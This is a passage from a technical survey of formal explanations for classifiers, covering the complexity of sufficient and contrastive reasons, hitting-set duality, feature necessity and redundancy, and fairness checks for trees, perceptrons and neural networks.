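- Otherwise, if b = 0, output the value of a.
- Otherwise, output the value of a.

The last line covers a, which has no incoming edges. The smallest dominating sets are {a,c} and {a,d}, and these are also the smallest sufficient reasons for (1,1,1,1). The set {a} is not sufficient because setting c = 0 and d = 0 makes the output 0, which corresponds to {a} not dominating d.

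This holds in general. Suppose that D dominates the graph, and fix its features at 1. If the tree reads a 0 at v, then v is outside D, so some vertex in D has an edge into v. That vertex is set to 1, so the tree outputs 1. Now suppose that D doesn't dominate some vertex v. Set v to 0, all the vertices after v to 1, and every other vertex outside D to 0. The tree follows the chain down to v, leaves it there, finds no 1 among the vertices with an edge into v, and outputs 0, so D is not a sufficient reason.

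The result is a decision tree that never repeats a test on a path, because a path that leaves the chain at v has tested only v and later vertices, while the vertices with an edge into v all come earlier.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason is hard because the opposing leaves overlap. A sufficient reason needs at least one feature from each leaf's clause in the complete reason. One feature can cover many clauses, and the best choice depends on which clauses the other features already cover. De Colnet and Marquis's construction therefore gives a second proof of NP-hardness, since it is NP-hard to find a smallest set that shares an element with every set in a collection.

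A related task is to confirm that a given sufficient reason is a smallest one. *ExplAIner* (2026), which proposes a query language for explanations, shows that this is hard for trees as well. Its reduction extends a tree with k + 1 new features that together form a sufficient reason. If the original tree has a reason with at most k features, that reason also works in the extended tree and is smaller. Otherwise, the k + 1 new features are a smallest reason. Confirming that they are therefore requires proving that the original tree has no reason of size k or less. An analyst who receives a three-feature explanation from a tree can quickly verify that it suffices and that no feature in it is superfluous, but there may be no quick way to verify that no two features would suffice.

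### The smallest reason in a perceptron

For perceptrons, Barceló and colleagues find a smallest reason with a greedy algorithm. For a positive instance, they score each feature i by how strongly its current value supports the decision. The score is wᵢ if the value is 1 and −wᵢ if it is 0. The algorithm fixes features from the highest score down and stops as soon as the worst completion reaches the threshold.

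For the input (1,1,1,1), the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 1. With nothing fixed, the worst completion sums to 0. Fixing x1 raises this to 3, and fixing x2 as well raises it to 5, which is the threshold, so the algorithm returns {1,2}. For the input (1,0,1,1), the scores are 3, −2, 1 and 1. The algorithm fixes x1, x3 and x4 in turn, raising the sum to 3, 4 and then 5. No smaller reason exists, because the two highest-scoring features raise the sum only to 4.

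A negative decision works the same way with the directions reversed. The instance (1,0,1,0) has sum 4. With all features open, the largest possible sum is 7, and a reason has to bring this below 5. Fixing x2 at 0 lowers it by 2 and fixing x4 at 0 lowers it by 1, while fixing x1 or x3 at 1 changes nothing. Both reductions are needed, so {2,4} is the smallest reason.

The algorithm is correct because fixing a feature adds its score to the worst-case sum if the score is positive and adds nothing otherwise, whichever other features are fixed. No set of k features can therefore add more than the k with the highest scores. Barceló and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument, taking any competing reason of the same size and swapping its features one at a time for higher-scoring ones. No swap lowers the worst-case sum.

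If the deletion algorithm tries features from the lowest score to the highest, it selects the same set as the greedy method. A program can therefore find a best order for a perceptron from its weights, and sorting takes most of the running time. This query is easier for perceptrons than for decision trees, although people commonly consider both interpretable.

### The smallest reason in a neural network

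For MLPs the problem is Σ2-complete. Bassan and colleagues explain intuitively why this is harder than for trees. The problem is hard for trees because there are exponentially many candidate sets, although each is easy to check. MLPs have just as many candidates, and checking even one is coNP-complete. The question is whether there is a set of k features such that, for all values of the other features, the decision stays the same, which matches the "there is, for all" form of Σ2.

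The account shows that the problem belongs to Σ2, but not that it can't be easier. Finding a subset-minimal reason also involves many candidates and a hard check, yet it needs only n checks. To prove that the smallest-reason problem is Σ2-hard, Barceló and colleagues reduce from Shortest Implicant Core, which Christopher Umans had shown to be Σ2-complete. Its input is a DNF formula and a number k. The last term of the formula, called the core, is an implicant, and the question is whether some implicant with at most k literals uses only literals from the core.

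This is close to asking for a small sufficient reason, and it seems natural to convert the formula into a network and explain an instance in which the core is true. However, an instance has to give a value to every variable, including those outside the core, and a sufficient reason may then use them. The following formula has the core a1 AND a2 AND a3 AND a4:

(c AND a1 AND a2) OR (NOT c AND a3 AND a4) OR (a1 AND a2 AND a3 AND a4).

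Let k be 3. No three literals of the core form an implicant, so the correct answer is no. If a4 is missing, for example, the formula is false when c = 0 and a4 = 0. But an instance with c = 1 has the three-feature reason {c, a1, a2}, and one with c = 0 has {c, a3, a4}, so the answer for the network is wrongly yes whichever value we choose for c.

Barceló and colleagues solve this by writing the formula out k + 1 times and joining the versions with AND. All versions share the core variables, but each has its own copies of the other variables. In the example there are four versions, with c1, c2, c3 and c4. A reason with at most three features leaves at least one of these copies open. If it leaves c2 open, it has to make the second version true whatever c2 is. Its core literals must then be an implicant of the original formula by themselves, and three of them are not enough. Conversely, a short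 implicant within the core makes every version true, so it is still a sufficient reason. The combined formula is no longer a DNF, but this doesn't matter because any formula can be converted to an MLP.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can find a smallest reason for every network with only polynomially many calls to a verifier, even if each call is instantaneous. Bassan and colleagues therefore consider the task infeasible. The same verifier can be used to find a subset-minimal reason in n calls, but that reason may be much larger than the smallest one.

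### Reasons that are nearly smallest

When the smallest reason is too hard to find, one of nearly the smallest size might be enough. For decision trees, we can build one from the clauses of the complete reason by repeatedly choosing the feature that occurs in the most clauses not yet covered. By a standard result on such covering problems, the resulting reason is at most about 1 + ln m times as large as the smallest one, where m is the number of opposing leaves. With 1,000 opposing leaves, the factor is below eight. De Colnet and Marquis's construction carries over the known limits on approximating the covering problem, so we can't expect a much better factor.

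Neural networks don't allow an approximation this good. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) considers "robust" sufficient reasons, which only have to preserve the decision while the open features stay within some distance of their original values. Approximating the smallest robust reason within a factor of n^(1/2−ε) is Σ2-hard for every ε > 0, where n is the number of features (for 10,000 features, n^(1/2) is 100). The proof again uses Shortest Implicant Core and copies variables.

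Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves a much stronger negative result for trees than the logarithmic factor would suggest. In spite of the title, his theorem is about δ-sufficient reasons, which need to preserve the decision only with probability at least δ when the open features take random values. For every ε > 0, he shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two kinds of input:

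- some set of at most n^ε features preserves the decision with probability at least 1 − ε;
- every set that preserves it with probability at least ε has at least n − n^ε features.

Suppose n is 10,000 and ε is 1/4. In one case, ten features preserve the decision at least 75% of the time, while in the other, any set that preserves it even 25% of the time contains at least 9,990 features. (These figures only illustrate the scale, because the theorem is about growing n and doesn't establish the gap at this particular size.) Wäldchen and colleagues had already proved the same gap for Boolean circuits, assuming P ≠ NP. Kozachinskiy needs a slightly stronger assumption, that satisfiability has no quasi-polynomial algorithm (one whose running time is 2 to the power of a polynomial in log n).

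The method for circuits does not work for trees because it relies on the hardness of satisfiability, which is easy for trees. Kozachinskiy begins with a different problem: given a tree, choose which features to fix at 1, leaving the rest random, to maximize the probability that the tree outputs 1. He encodes a constraint problem in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true. A variable is true if its feature is left random and false if its feature is fixed. The tree uses some of its other random features to pick a clause. If an auxiliary feature and exactly one of the clause's features are random, the tree then outputs 1 with probability 3/4. Otherwise, the probability is at most 5/8.

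This gives only a small difference between constraint problems that have a solution and those that are far from having one. To widen it, the proof chains many independent copies of the tree into one tree that outputs 1 if enough of the copies do. The combined tree has quasi-polynomial size, so the proof needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

So far, the number of fixed features hasn't mattered. To make it matter, Kozachinskiy adds a very large block of new features and makes the tree also output 1 whenever the whole block is 1. If fixing some of the original features makes an output of 1 almost certain, those features form a tiny reason. Otherwise, a reason has to fix nearly all the features in the block, because each one left open halves the chance that the whole block is 1.

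The theorem does not extend to exact sufficient reasons in trees, for which the logarithmic guarantee holds. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) later obtained a related result for δ-sufficient reasons in neural networks and tree ensembles when the open features take their values from a given dataset. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees any bounded approximation factor, even if the dataset contains only one point. With a single point, we can check a proposed set by evaluating the model once, so the difficulty is entirely in finding the set.

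## Contrastive reasons: the smallest change that reverses a decision

A rejected applicant may want to know which entries to change more than which ones guaranteed the refusal. Those entries form a contrastive reason, a set of features whose change can reverse the decision while the others stay fixed. Not every feature in the set has to change, so adding features to a contrastive reason always gives another one. The informative contrastive reasons are again the subset-minimal ones and the smallest ones.

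The positive instance (1,1,1,1) has the minimal contrastive reasons {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, so changing x1 alone reverses the decision. The negative instance (0,0,0,0) becomes positive only if x1 = 1 and the bracketed part of f is true. Its minimal contrastive reasons are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, so reversing the decision takes at least two changes.

Barceló and colleagues call the query "minimum change required". Given a model, an instance x and a number k, the problem is to decide whether changing at most k features of x can reverse the model's decision.

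### Sets of features and changed inputs

A counterfactual explanation is a complete input with a different label, usually one close to the original. For the input (1,1,1,1), the set {2,3} is a contrastive reason and (1,0,0,1) is a counterfactual. With binary features, each minimal contrastive reason determines exactly one counterfactual, obtained by changing every feature in the set. This fails for non-minimal sets. For the input (1,0,1,0), the set {1,2} is a contrastive reason because changing x2 alone gives a positive instance, but changing both features gives (0,1,1,0), which is still negative.

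Features with more than two values weaken the connection further, since changing every feature in a minimal contrastive reason may leave the decision unchanged, as with the admissions classifier described earlier. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) describes "general necessary reasons", which remove this ambiguity by listing sets of values. In its example, a decision tree classifies an overweight patient with blood type A as susceptible to a disease. One general necessary reason is "blood type A or B, or a weight that is under or over normal". Every change that makes this statement false reverses the decision, such as a change to normal weight and blood type AB.

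As *Unifying Formal Explanations* states, the size of a smallest contrastive reason equals the distance to the nearest counterfactual when distance is the number of changed features (the Hamming distance). Under another distance, the two can differ. Suppose that changing x1 adds 5 to the distance and changing any other feature adds 1. The nearest counterfactual to (1,1,1,1) then changes x2 and one of x3 and x4, at a distance of 2, although {1} is still the smallest contrastive reason.

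Contrastive reasons are closely related to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model classifies differently. Marques-Silva notes that a set of features S is a contrastive reason exactly when there is an adversarial example that leaves all features outside S unchanged, provided the allowed distance is large enough.

### The cheapest path through a diagram

Barceló and colleagues compute the minimum change for FBDDs in linear time. They adapt an algorithm that Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) gave in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* for ordered decision diagrams, where every path tests the features in the same order. Shih and colleagues call the minimum change the "robustness" of the decision.

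The algorithm gives every node a number, the fewest changes needed to get from that node to a leaf with the opposite label. It works from the leaves up:

- A leaf with the opposite label gets 0, and a leaf with the current label gets ∞.
- At an inner node, following the edge that matches the instance costs nothing and following the other edge costs 1. The node gets the smaller of the two totals, each being the cost of an edge plus the number at its end.

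The number at the root is the answer. On the tree for f, the calculation goes as follows, with the cost of the 0-edge first in each pair:

| Node | Instance (1,1,1,1) | Instance (0,0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| x4 | min(1 + 0, 0 + ∞) = 1 | min(0 + ∞, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| x3 | min(1 + 0, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(0 + ∞, 1 + 1) = 2 |
| x2 | min(1 + 1, 0 + ∞) = 2 | min(0 + 2, 1 + 0) = 1 |
| x1 (root) | min(1 + 0, 0 + 2) = 1 | min(0 + ∞, 1 + 1) = 2 |

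To find the changed input, we start at the root and, at each node, follow the edge that gave the smaller total. For (0,0,0,0), we take the 1-edges at x1 and x2, which gives (1,1,0,0).

The method relies on freeness, which ensures that the total weight of a path is exactly the number of features on which it differs from the instance. An FBDD can have exponentially many paths, but the algorithm processes each node only once. It also works when changes to different features have different weights, since we can replace the 1 at each node with the weight of changing that feature.

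*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) compares the robustness of two networks that distinguish handwritten ones from twos in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels, after compiling each network into a tractable circuit. The networks had similar test accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%, but the smallest change that reversed a decision averaged 11.77 pixels for the first and 3.62 for the second. These averages cover all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, almost none of which look like digits, so they don't show how easily someone could reverse a network's decision on a real digit.

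### Sorting the weights of a perceptron

For perceptrons, Barceló and colleagues use the same scores as for the smallest sufficient reason. Changing a feature of a positive instance lowers the weighted sum by that feature's score. The algorithm changes the k features with the highest scores, skipping any whose score is not positive, and checks whether the sum falls below the threshold.

At (1,1,1,1), the scores are 3, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 7. To reverse the decision, the sum has to fall below the threshold of 5. Changing x1 lowers it to 4, so one change is enough. If x1 could not change, changing x2 would lower the sum only to 5, which still reaches the threshold, so x3 or x4 would have to change too.

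For a negative instance, the signs are reversed because the sum has to rise. At (0,0,0,0), changing x1 raises the sum from 0 to 3, and changing x2 as well raises it to 5, so the answer is 2 features, the same as for the tree.

The sorting method is correct, as before, because the effect of each change doesn't depend on the others. But if changes carry different penalties, sorting no longer works. We then want to move the sum far enough with the lowest total penalty, which is the knapsack problem. Deciding whether this can be done within a given penalty limit is NP-complete. The tractability of this query for perceptrons therefore depends on counting all changes equally.

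### Vertex cover in a neural network

For MLPs, minimum change required is NP-complete. It is in NP because the changed input is a certificate that we can check by counting the differences and running the network once. Barceló and colleagues prove hardness by reducing from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that includes at least one end of every edge.

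Take a graph with vertices a, b, c and d and edges a–b, b–c, c–d and b–d. The reduction turns each vertex into a feature and each edge into a clause:

(a OR b) AND (b OR c) AND (c OR d) AND (b OR d).

The instance to explain is all zeros, which makes the formula false. Changing a feature to 1 selects its vertex, and the formula becomes true exactly when the selected vertices cover every edge. No single vertex is enough, since even b, which covers three edges, misses c–d. Changing both b and c makes the formula true, so the minimum change is 2, the size of a smallest vertex cover.

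The general conversion from formulas to MLPs completes the proof, but a smaller network also works here. For each edge u–v, a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − u − v), which is 1 if neither end is in the cover and 0 otherwise. The output unit gives each hidden unit the weight −1 and has bias 0, so it outputs 1 exactly when every edge is covered. One hidden layer is therefore enough for NP-hardness, and detecting any effect of depth requires a finer analysis than these complexity classes provide.

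In this network, we can easily check whether a given set of features is a contrastive reason for the all-zeros instance by setting them all to 1 and evaluating the network. The only hard part is choosing the set. For MLPs in general, checking a given set is also NP-complete, because a set is a contrastive reason exactly when the remaining features are not a sufficient reason.

Shi and colleagues describe robustness as coNP-complete for general Boolean functions. This agrees with the NP-completeness result because they ask the opposite question, whether a reversal needs more than k changes. They note that a satisfiability solver can answer the question for each k, and that binary search then finds the minimum. With 1,000 features, this takes about ten calls. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is harder (Σ2-complete) because the set must guarantee the decision for all completions, whereas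 a contrastive reason needs only one changed input that reverses it.

### Hitting-set duality

A hitting set contains at least one element from each set in a collection. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its minimal contrastive reasons, and vice versa. For (1,1,1,1), the minimal contrastive reasons are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, and their minimal hitting sets are the minimal sufficient reasons {1,2} and {1,3,4}. The minimal hitting sets of these two sufficient reasons are again {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}.

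Their proof uses a 1987 theorem by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faulty systems. They combine the statements x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and so on with the assumption that the model gives a different label, which produces a contradiction. A minimal sufficient reason is a minimal group of these statements that still contradicts the assumption. A minimal contrastive reason is a minimal group whose removal eliminates the contradiction. Reiter's theorem relates the two kinds of group.

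A direct proof is also short, and *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) gives one for a more general setting in which some input values may be missing. For complete inputs, it comes down to showing that a set S is a sufficient reason exactly when it meets every contrastive reason:

1. Suppose S misses some contrastive reason C. Some change within C reverses the decision while every feature in S keeps its value, so S is not sufficient.
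2. Suppose S is not sufficient. Some change to the features outside S reverses the decision, so those features form a contrastive reason, and S misses it.

Every contrastive reason contains a minimal one, so S only needs to intersect the minimal ones. The sufficient reasons are therefore the hitting sets of the minimal contrastive reasons, and the minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets. Swapping the two kinds of reason in the argument proves the other direction.

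A feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive reason (*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, 2022). If no minimal contrastive reason contained the feature, we could drop it from any hitting set.

The duality does not require binary features or only two classes, but Ignatiev and colleagues stress that it applies only when a change to *any* other label counts. Someone who wants to know how to get from "refuse" to "grant", when the model could also answer "refer to a manager", is asking for a targeted contrastive reason. Fixing a set of features that includes at least one from every such reason rules out "grant" but doesn't guarantee "refuse", because the model could still answer "refer to a manager".

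### Why one problem is easy for trees and the other hard

For a decision tree, the smallest change that reverses a decision is a shortest clause of the complete reason, and an algorithm can find it by checking each leaf with the opposite decision once. But a smallest sufficient reason is a smallest hitting set of all the clauses, which is NP-hard to find.

The duality is symmetric, so it does not make either problem harder than the other. The problems differ in difficulty for trees because we can read contrastive reasons off a tree's paths, but not sufficient ones. The reverse is true of the vertex-cover network. Fixing both ends of any edge at 0 guarantees the negative label, so the minimal sufficient reasons are the four edges {a,b}, {b,c}, {c,d} and {b,d}, which we can read directly off the graph. The smallest change is a smallest hitting set of these edges, or equivalently a smallest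 vertex cover.

The duality also suggests a way to find a smallest sufficient reason without listing all the contrastive reasons first. We find a smallest hitting set of those known so far and check whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample yields another contrastive reason, and we repeat the step. One run on (1,1,1,1) goes as follows:

| Contrastive reasons known | Smallest hitting set | Counterexample | New reason |
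|---|---|---|---|
| none | ∅ | (1,0,0,1) | {2,3} |
| {2,3} | {2} | (0,1,1,1) | {1} |
| {1}, {2,3} | {1,3} | (1,0,1,0) | {2,4} |
| {1}, {2,3}, {2,4} | {1,2} | none | |

{1,2} must be a smallest sufficient reason, because every sufficient reason shares an element with each of the three known sets, and no smaller set does. Computing the hitting sets is NP-hard, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), modern optimization solvers can do it in practice, and this approach is often more efficient than searching for a smallest explanation directly.

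Ignatiev and colleagues used the duality to list every minimal sufficient reason and every minimal contrastive reason for models that add up the votes of many small decision trees, with 50 trees per class. This took less than three seconds per decision on average on five of their six datasets, and about 17 seconds on the sixth. Decisions had about 2 to 67 minimal contrastive reasons on average, depending on the dataset, which was slightly more than the number of minimal sufficient reasons on every dataset. The contrastive reasons tended to be smaller, and many consisted of a single feature.

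They also found single-feature reasons for a similar model that separates real images of handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real image of a six, changing any one of many pixels near the edge reversed the decision. The generator often leaves a few gray pixels there, which rarely appear in real images, and the model had learned to rely on this flaw.

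## Necessary and redundant features

A feature is necessary if every sufficient reason for a decision includes it. For example, if changing a single pixel reverses a decision, that pixel is necessary. A feature is redundant if it appears in no subset-minimal sufficient reason. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, study both properties because a user may want to know whether a sensitive feature can occur in some explanation, or whether an uninteresting one must occur in all of them. They call a feature "relevant" if it is not redundant.

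Bassan and colleagues give an equivalent definition. Take any sufficient reason that contains the feature and remove the feature from it. If the feature is necessary, the rest is never sufficient, and if it is redundant, the rest is always sufficient. Many features are neither:

| Instance | Minimal sufficient reasons | Necessary | Neither | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,1) | {1,2} and {1,3,4} | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | none |
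| (1,1,0,0) | {1,2} | 1, 2 | none | 3, 4 |

A decision can also have no necessary features. Huang, Cooper and colleagues give the example of a classifier with four features that outputs 1 when at least two of the first three are 1. For the all-ones instance, the minimal reasons are {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. The first three features are relevant but none is necessary, and the fourth is redundant.

### Testing necessity with one change

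To find out if a feature is necessary, we check whether all the other features together are a sufficient reason. If they are, they contain a minimal reason without the feature, so it isn't necessary. If they are not, no smaller set without the feature is sufficient either, so the feature is necessary.

With binary features, fixing all but one leaves only two completions, the instance itself and the instance with that feature changed. A feature is therefore necessary exactly when changing it alone reverses the decision. At (1,1,1,1), changing x1 makes f output 0, while changing x2, x3 or x4 alone leaves the output at 1, so only x1 is necessary.

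Testing whether a feature is necessary takes two evaluations of the model, and finding all the necessary features takes n + 1. Both tasks therefore take polynomial time for FBDDs, perceptrons and MLPs. Checking whether an arbitrary set of features is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for MLPs, but the necessity test is easier because only one feature can vary. Huang, Cooper and colleagues had linked the complexity of testing necessity to that of checking sufficient reasons in general, which gave a polynomial bound for trees and several kinds of circuit but not for neural networks. Bassan and colleagues proved a polynomial bound for MLPs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, extended the result to every model that can be evaluated efficiently, as long as the feature has few possible values.

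For an FBDD, one algorithm finds all the necessary features in a single pass. It labels each node with the output that the instance would get if it started there, then follows the instance's path from the root. The feature tested at a node on this path is necessary exactly when the node's two children have different labels. On the tree for f with the instance (1,1,0,0), the x3 and x4 nodes get label 0. The x2 node on the path has a 1-leaf on one side and the x3 node on the other, so feature 2 is necessary. The method relies on freeness, because otherwise the same feature could be tested again further down the path and change the output there too.

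The restriction to few values is important. A feature with d values needs up to d evaluations, and a numerical feature may have too many values to try. In a decision tree, only the intervals between the tree's thresholds matter, so one value from each is enough. A perceptron needs only the lowest and the highest value. An MLP has no such shortcut. Suppose that an integer feature z ranges from 0 to 2ᵐ − 1. Its leading binary digit is

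max(0, z − 2ᵐ⁻¹ + 1) − max(0, z − 2ᵐ⁻¹),

and further layers can extract the remaining digits in the same way and evaluate any Boolean formula on them. If the formula is false when all digits are 0, then z is necessary for the decision at z = 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. For MLPs with such inputs, necessity is NP-hard even if the network has only one feature.

### Certificates for relevance

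To prove that a feature is relevant, we need a sufficient set S that stops being sufficient when the feature is removed. Every minimal reason inside S then contains the feature. Changing only the feature's value does not show whether it is redundant. On (1,1,1,1), for example, changing x2, x3 or x4 alone does not reverse the decision, but all three are relevant.

For FBDDs and perceptrons, we can check both conditions in polynomial time, so S is a certificate. Relevance is therefore in NP and redundancy in coNP. For MLPs, checking a set is itself a coNP-complete problem, so relevance is in Σ2 and redundancy in Π2. These bounds turn out to be tight, except for decision trees:

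| Model class | Necessity | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | P | P |
| FBDDs | P | coNP-complete |
| Perceptrons | P | coNP-complete |
| MLPs | P | Π2-complete |

A paper about relevance will report "NP-complete" where one about redundancy reports "coNP-complete", although the theorem is the same.

Huang, Cooper and colleagues search for such a set S with a satisfiability solver. One of their algorithms handles monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises. The solver proposes a set that contains the target feature, and every failed proposal adds a constraint on later ones. Since f is monotonic, the algorithm can test feature 3 at (1,1,1,1):

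| Proposed set | Result | Constraint on later sets |
|---|---|---|
| {3} | not sufficient | include 1, 2 or 4 |
| {1,2,3} | sufficient, also without 3 | leave out 1 or 2 |
| {1,3} | not sufficient | include 2 or 4 |
| {1,3,4} | sufficient, but not without 3 | none: feature 3 is relevant |

If the constraints ever contradict each other, the feature is redundant. Each proposal is quick to check, but the search may need exponentially many proposals. The same algorithm works for perceptrons, which become monotonic once we swap 0 and 1 for every feature with a negative weight.

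### Why FBDDs are harder than trees

Huang, Cooper and colleagues prove hardness for FBDDs by reducing from satisfiability. Take the formula (a OR b) AND (NOT a). The reduction gives each occurrence of a variable its own feature, here a1 and b1 for the first clause and a2 for the second, and adds a target feature t. The diagram tests t first:

- If t = 1, it outputs 1 when every clause contains a true literal: (a1 OR b1) AND NOT a2.
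- If t = 0, it outputs 1 when two true literals contradict each other: a1 AND NOT a2.

The instance to explain has t = 1 and makes every literal true, so a1 = b1 = 1 and a2 = 0. A set that contains t is sufficient if it fixes at least one literal in each clause. If two of the fixed literals contradict each other, as a1 and a2 do, the output is 1 for t = 0 as well, so t is superfluous. But b1 and a2 don't contradict each other, so {t, b1, a2} is a minimal reason, which corresponds to the satisfying assignment a = 0, b = 1. In general, t is relevant exactly when we can pick a literal from each clause without contradiction, that is, when the formula is satisfiable.

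The diagram stays small because all the ways of satisfying one clause lead to the same node, where the next clause begins. A tree would need a separate copy of the remaining clauses for each way, so m clauses of three literals each would produce 3ᵐ copies of the end of the tree.

For decision trees, it is easy to check whether a feature is redundant. A feature is relevant exactly when some minimal contrastive reason contains it. To find these reasons, we take the clause from each leaf that predicts the opposite class and drop any clause that contains another. At (1,1,0,0), feature 3 appears in one leaf's clause, x2 OR NOT x3, but we drop that clause because another leaf's clause is x2, so feature 3 is redundant.

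*On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (Huang, Izza and colleagues, 2021) showed that one can list all the minimal contrastive reasons of a decision tree in polynomial time. The 2022 paper credits that work with the polynomial bound for relevance. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extended the bound to trees with numerical features. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size.

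Many papers loosely call FBDDs "decision trees", but the complexity of identifying redundant features differs between the two. For actual trees, redundant features can be identified in polynomial time, both for one input and for all inputs at once. Bassan and colleagues write that the one-input version is harder for decision trees, but their table lists FBDDs, and the hardness result they cite is for FBDDs. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for actual trees, so the loose name doesn't change whether that problem is hard.

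Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that, for trees, it is NP-complete to decide whether some minimal reason contains all the features in a given set. Testing each feature separately is not enough, because features can be relevant individually without appearing in the same minimal reason, as features 2 and 3 are at (1,1,1,1). If the size of the set is fixed, the problem is polynomial. Counting the minimal reasons that contain a given feature is #P-complete for trees.

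Ordered decision diagrams lie between trees and FBDDs, and Capdevielle and Cifuentes list redundancy for them as an open problem. The reduction from satisfiability doesn't apply to them, because the diagram it constructs tests the features clause by clause when t = 1 and variable by variable when t = 0. An ordered diagram must use the same order in both cases.

### Perceptrons and subset sum

For a positive instance of a perceptron, let R be the total that a set of fixed features has to add to the worst-case sum to be sufficient, and let c be the contribution of the feature we are testing. The feature is relevant exactly when some set of other features has a total s with

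R − c ≤ s < R.

A feature is redundant if adding it never brings a set of other features from below R to at least R. At (1,1,1,1), the contributions are 3, 2, 1 and 1, and R is 5. Feature 3 contributes 1, so it is not redundant if some set of other features totals at least 4 and less than 5, as features 1 and 4 do. At (1,1,0,0), features 3 and 4 are both redundant because they contribute nothing to any total.

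The greedy algorithm for the smallest reason only needs a total of at least R, so larger contributions always help. Here the total must fall in a range just below R, which may be very narrow. Bassan and colleagues use this restriction to reduce from subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of a given list of positive integers add up to exactly T. The perceptron has one feature for each integer, with that integer as its weight, and one extra feature with weight 1/2. The threshold is T + 1/4, and the instance is all ones. The extra feature is relevant only if some of the integers add up to at least T − 1/4 and less than T + 1/4, and since their sum is an integer, it must be T.

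With the integers 3, 5 and 6 and T = 8, the extra feature is relevant because 3 + 5 = 8. With T = 10, it is redundant, since no selection adds up to 10.

This proof needs large numbers, and redundancy becomes tractable if the weights are small integers. We can then compute every total below R that the other features can produce. We start with 0 and, for each feature in turn, add its contribution to all the totals found so far. For feature 3 at (1,1,1,1), the other contributions are 3, 2 and 1:

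- After the 3, the possible totals are 0 and 3.
- After the 2, they are 0, 2 and 3.
- After the 1, they are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

The list contains 4, so feature 3 is relevant. With n features and integer weights between −W and W, the method tracks at most about nW totals and takes about n²W steps. For 1,000 features and weights between −127 and 127, that is about 127 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. This is consistent with the coNP-completeness result because the running time grows with the value of the weights, which is exponential in the number of bits needed to write them. Rounding large weights would shorten the list, but it could also change the classifier and therefore the answer.

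The redundant features are those with the smallest contributions. If feature i is relevant, then so is every feature j that contributes at least as much. The set that proves i relevant also proves j relevant if it doesn't contain j. If it does contain j, replacing j with i gives a set that proves j relevant. We can therefore sort the features by contribution and find the cutoff by binary search. With 1,000 features, about ten tests are enough to classify them all.

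### Neural networks

The hardness of redundancy for MLPs follows from a result about DNF formulas. Huang, Izza and colleagues proved that deciding whether a feature is relevant is Σ2-hard for DNF classifiers, and DNF formulas can be converted to MLPs in polynomial time.

For networks, a construction similar to the one for FBDDs also works. Suppose we want to know whether one can set the variables x1, …, xm so that a formula ψ is true whatever the variables y1, …, yr are. The classifier has a feature for each y, two features pⱼ and qⱼ for each xⱼ, standing for "xⱼ is true" and "xⱼ is false", and a target feature t. Its output is always 1 if some pⱼ and qⱼ are both 1. Otherwise:

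- If t = 1, it outputs 1 when exactly one feature in each pair is 1 and ψ is true for the corresponding values.
- If t = 0, it outputs 1 when at least one y is 1.

The instance is all ones. Suppose a set is sufficient with t but not without it. The set can't fix both features of a pair, or any y, because that alone would guarantee an output of 1 when t = 0. To be sufficient with t, it must fix one feature of each pair, since otherwise both could be 0. These choices assign values to the x variables, and ψ must then be true for every setting of the y variables. Conversely, any assignment with this property gives a set that proves t relevant.

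### Protected features

Bassan and colleagues relate both properties to fairness. A decision should not depend on a protected feature such as gender or age, so that feature should be redundant. If it is necessary, the decision is biased. An auditor can detect this kind of bias in any of these models by changing the protected feature and running the model once more. But confirming that the feature is redundant may be infeasible, especially for a neural network.

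A decision can pass the one-change test and still be biased when there are several protected features. Suppose x2 and x3 are both protected. At (1,1,1,1), neither is necessary, but changing both gives (1,0,0,1), which f rejects, so the decision is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. An auditor would have to test combinations of changes, and with 20 protected features there are more than a million.

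Redundancy also applies to only one decision. Suppose x3 is a protected feature. It is redundant at (1,1,0,0), but changing it at (1,0,1,1) reverses the outcome. A classifier is free of bias on a protected feature only if that feature is redundant for every input.

Neither property accounts for proxies. If a lender leaves ethnicity out of its model, ethnicity is trivially redundant, but the applicant's postcode can still carry much of the same information. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that there are many other notions of bias and fairness. Some compare outcomes across groups of people, which requires data about the population as well as the classifier.

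## Counting completions and reasons that hold with high probability

So far we have asked whether every completion of a partial input keeps a label, or whether some completion changes it. We can also count the completions that receive a given label. The completion count of a partial input is the number of its completions that the model labels 1. Under f, the partial input (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) has eight completions and a completion count of 5. The share, 5/8, is the probability of a positive decision when x1 is 1 and each open feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the journal example of Barceló and colleagues, the editor gives this kind of probability when telling an author that the journal accepts only one in 20 papers that don't cite it.

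### Counting in a diagram

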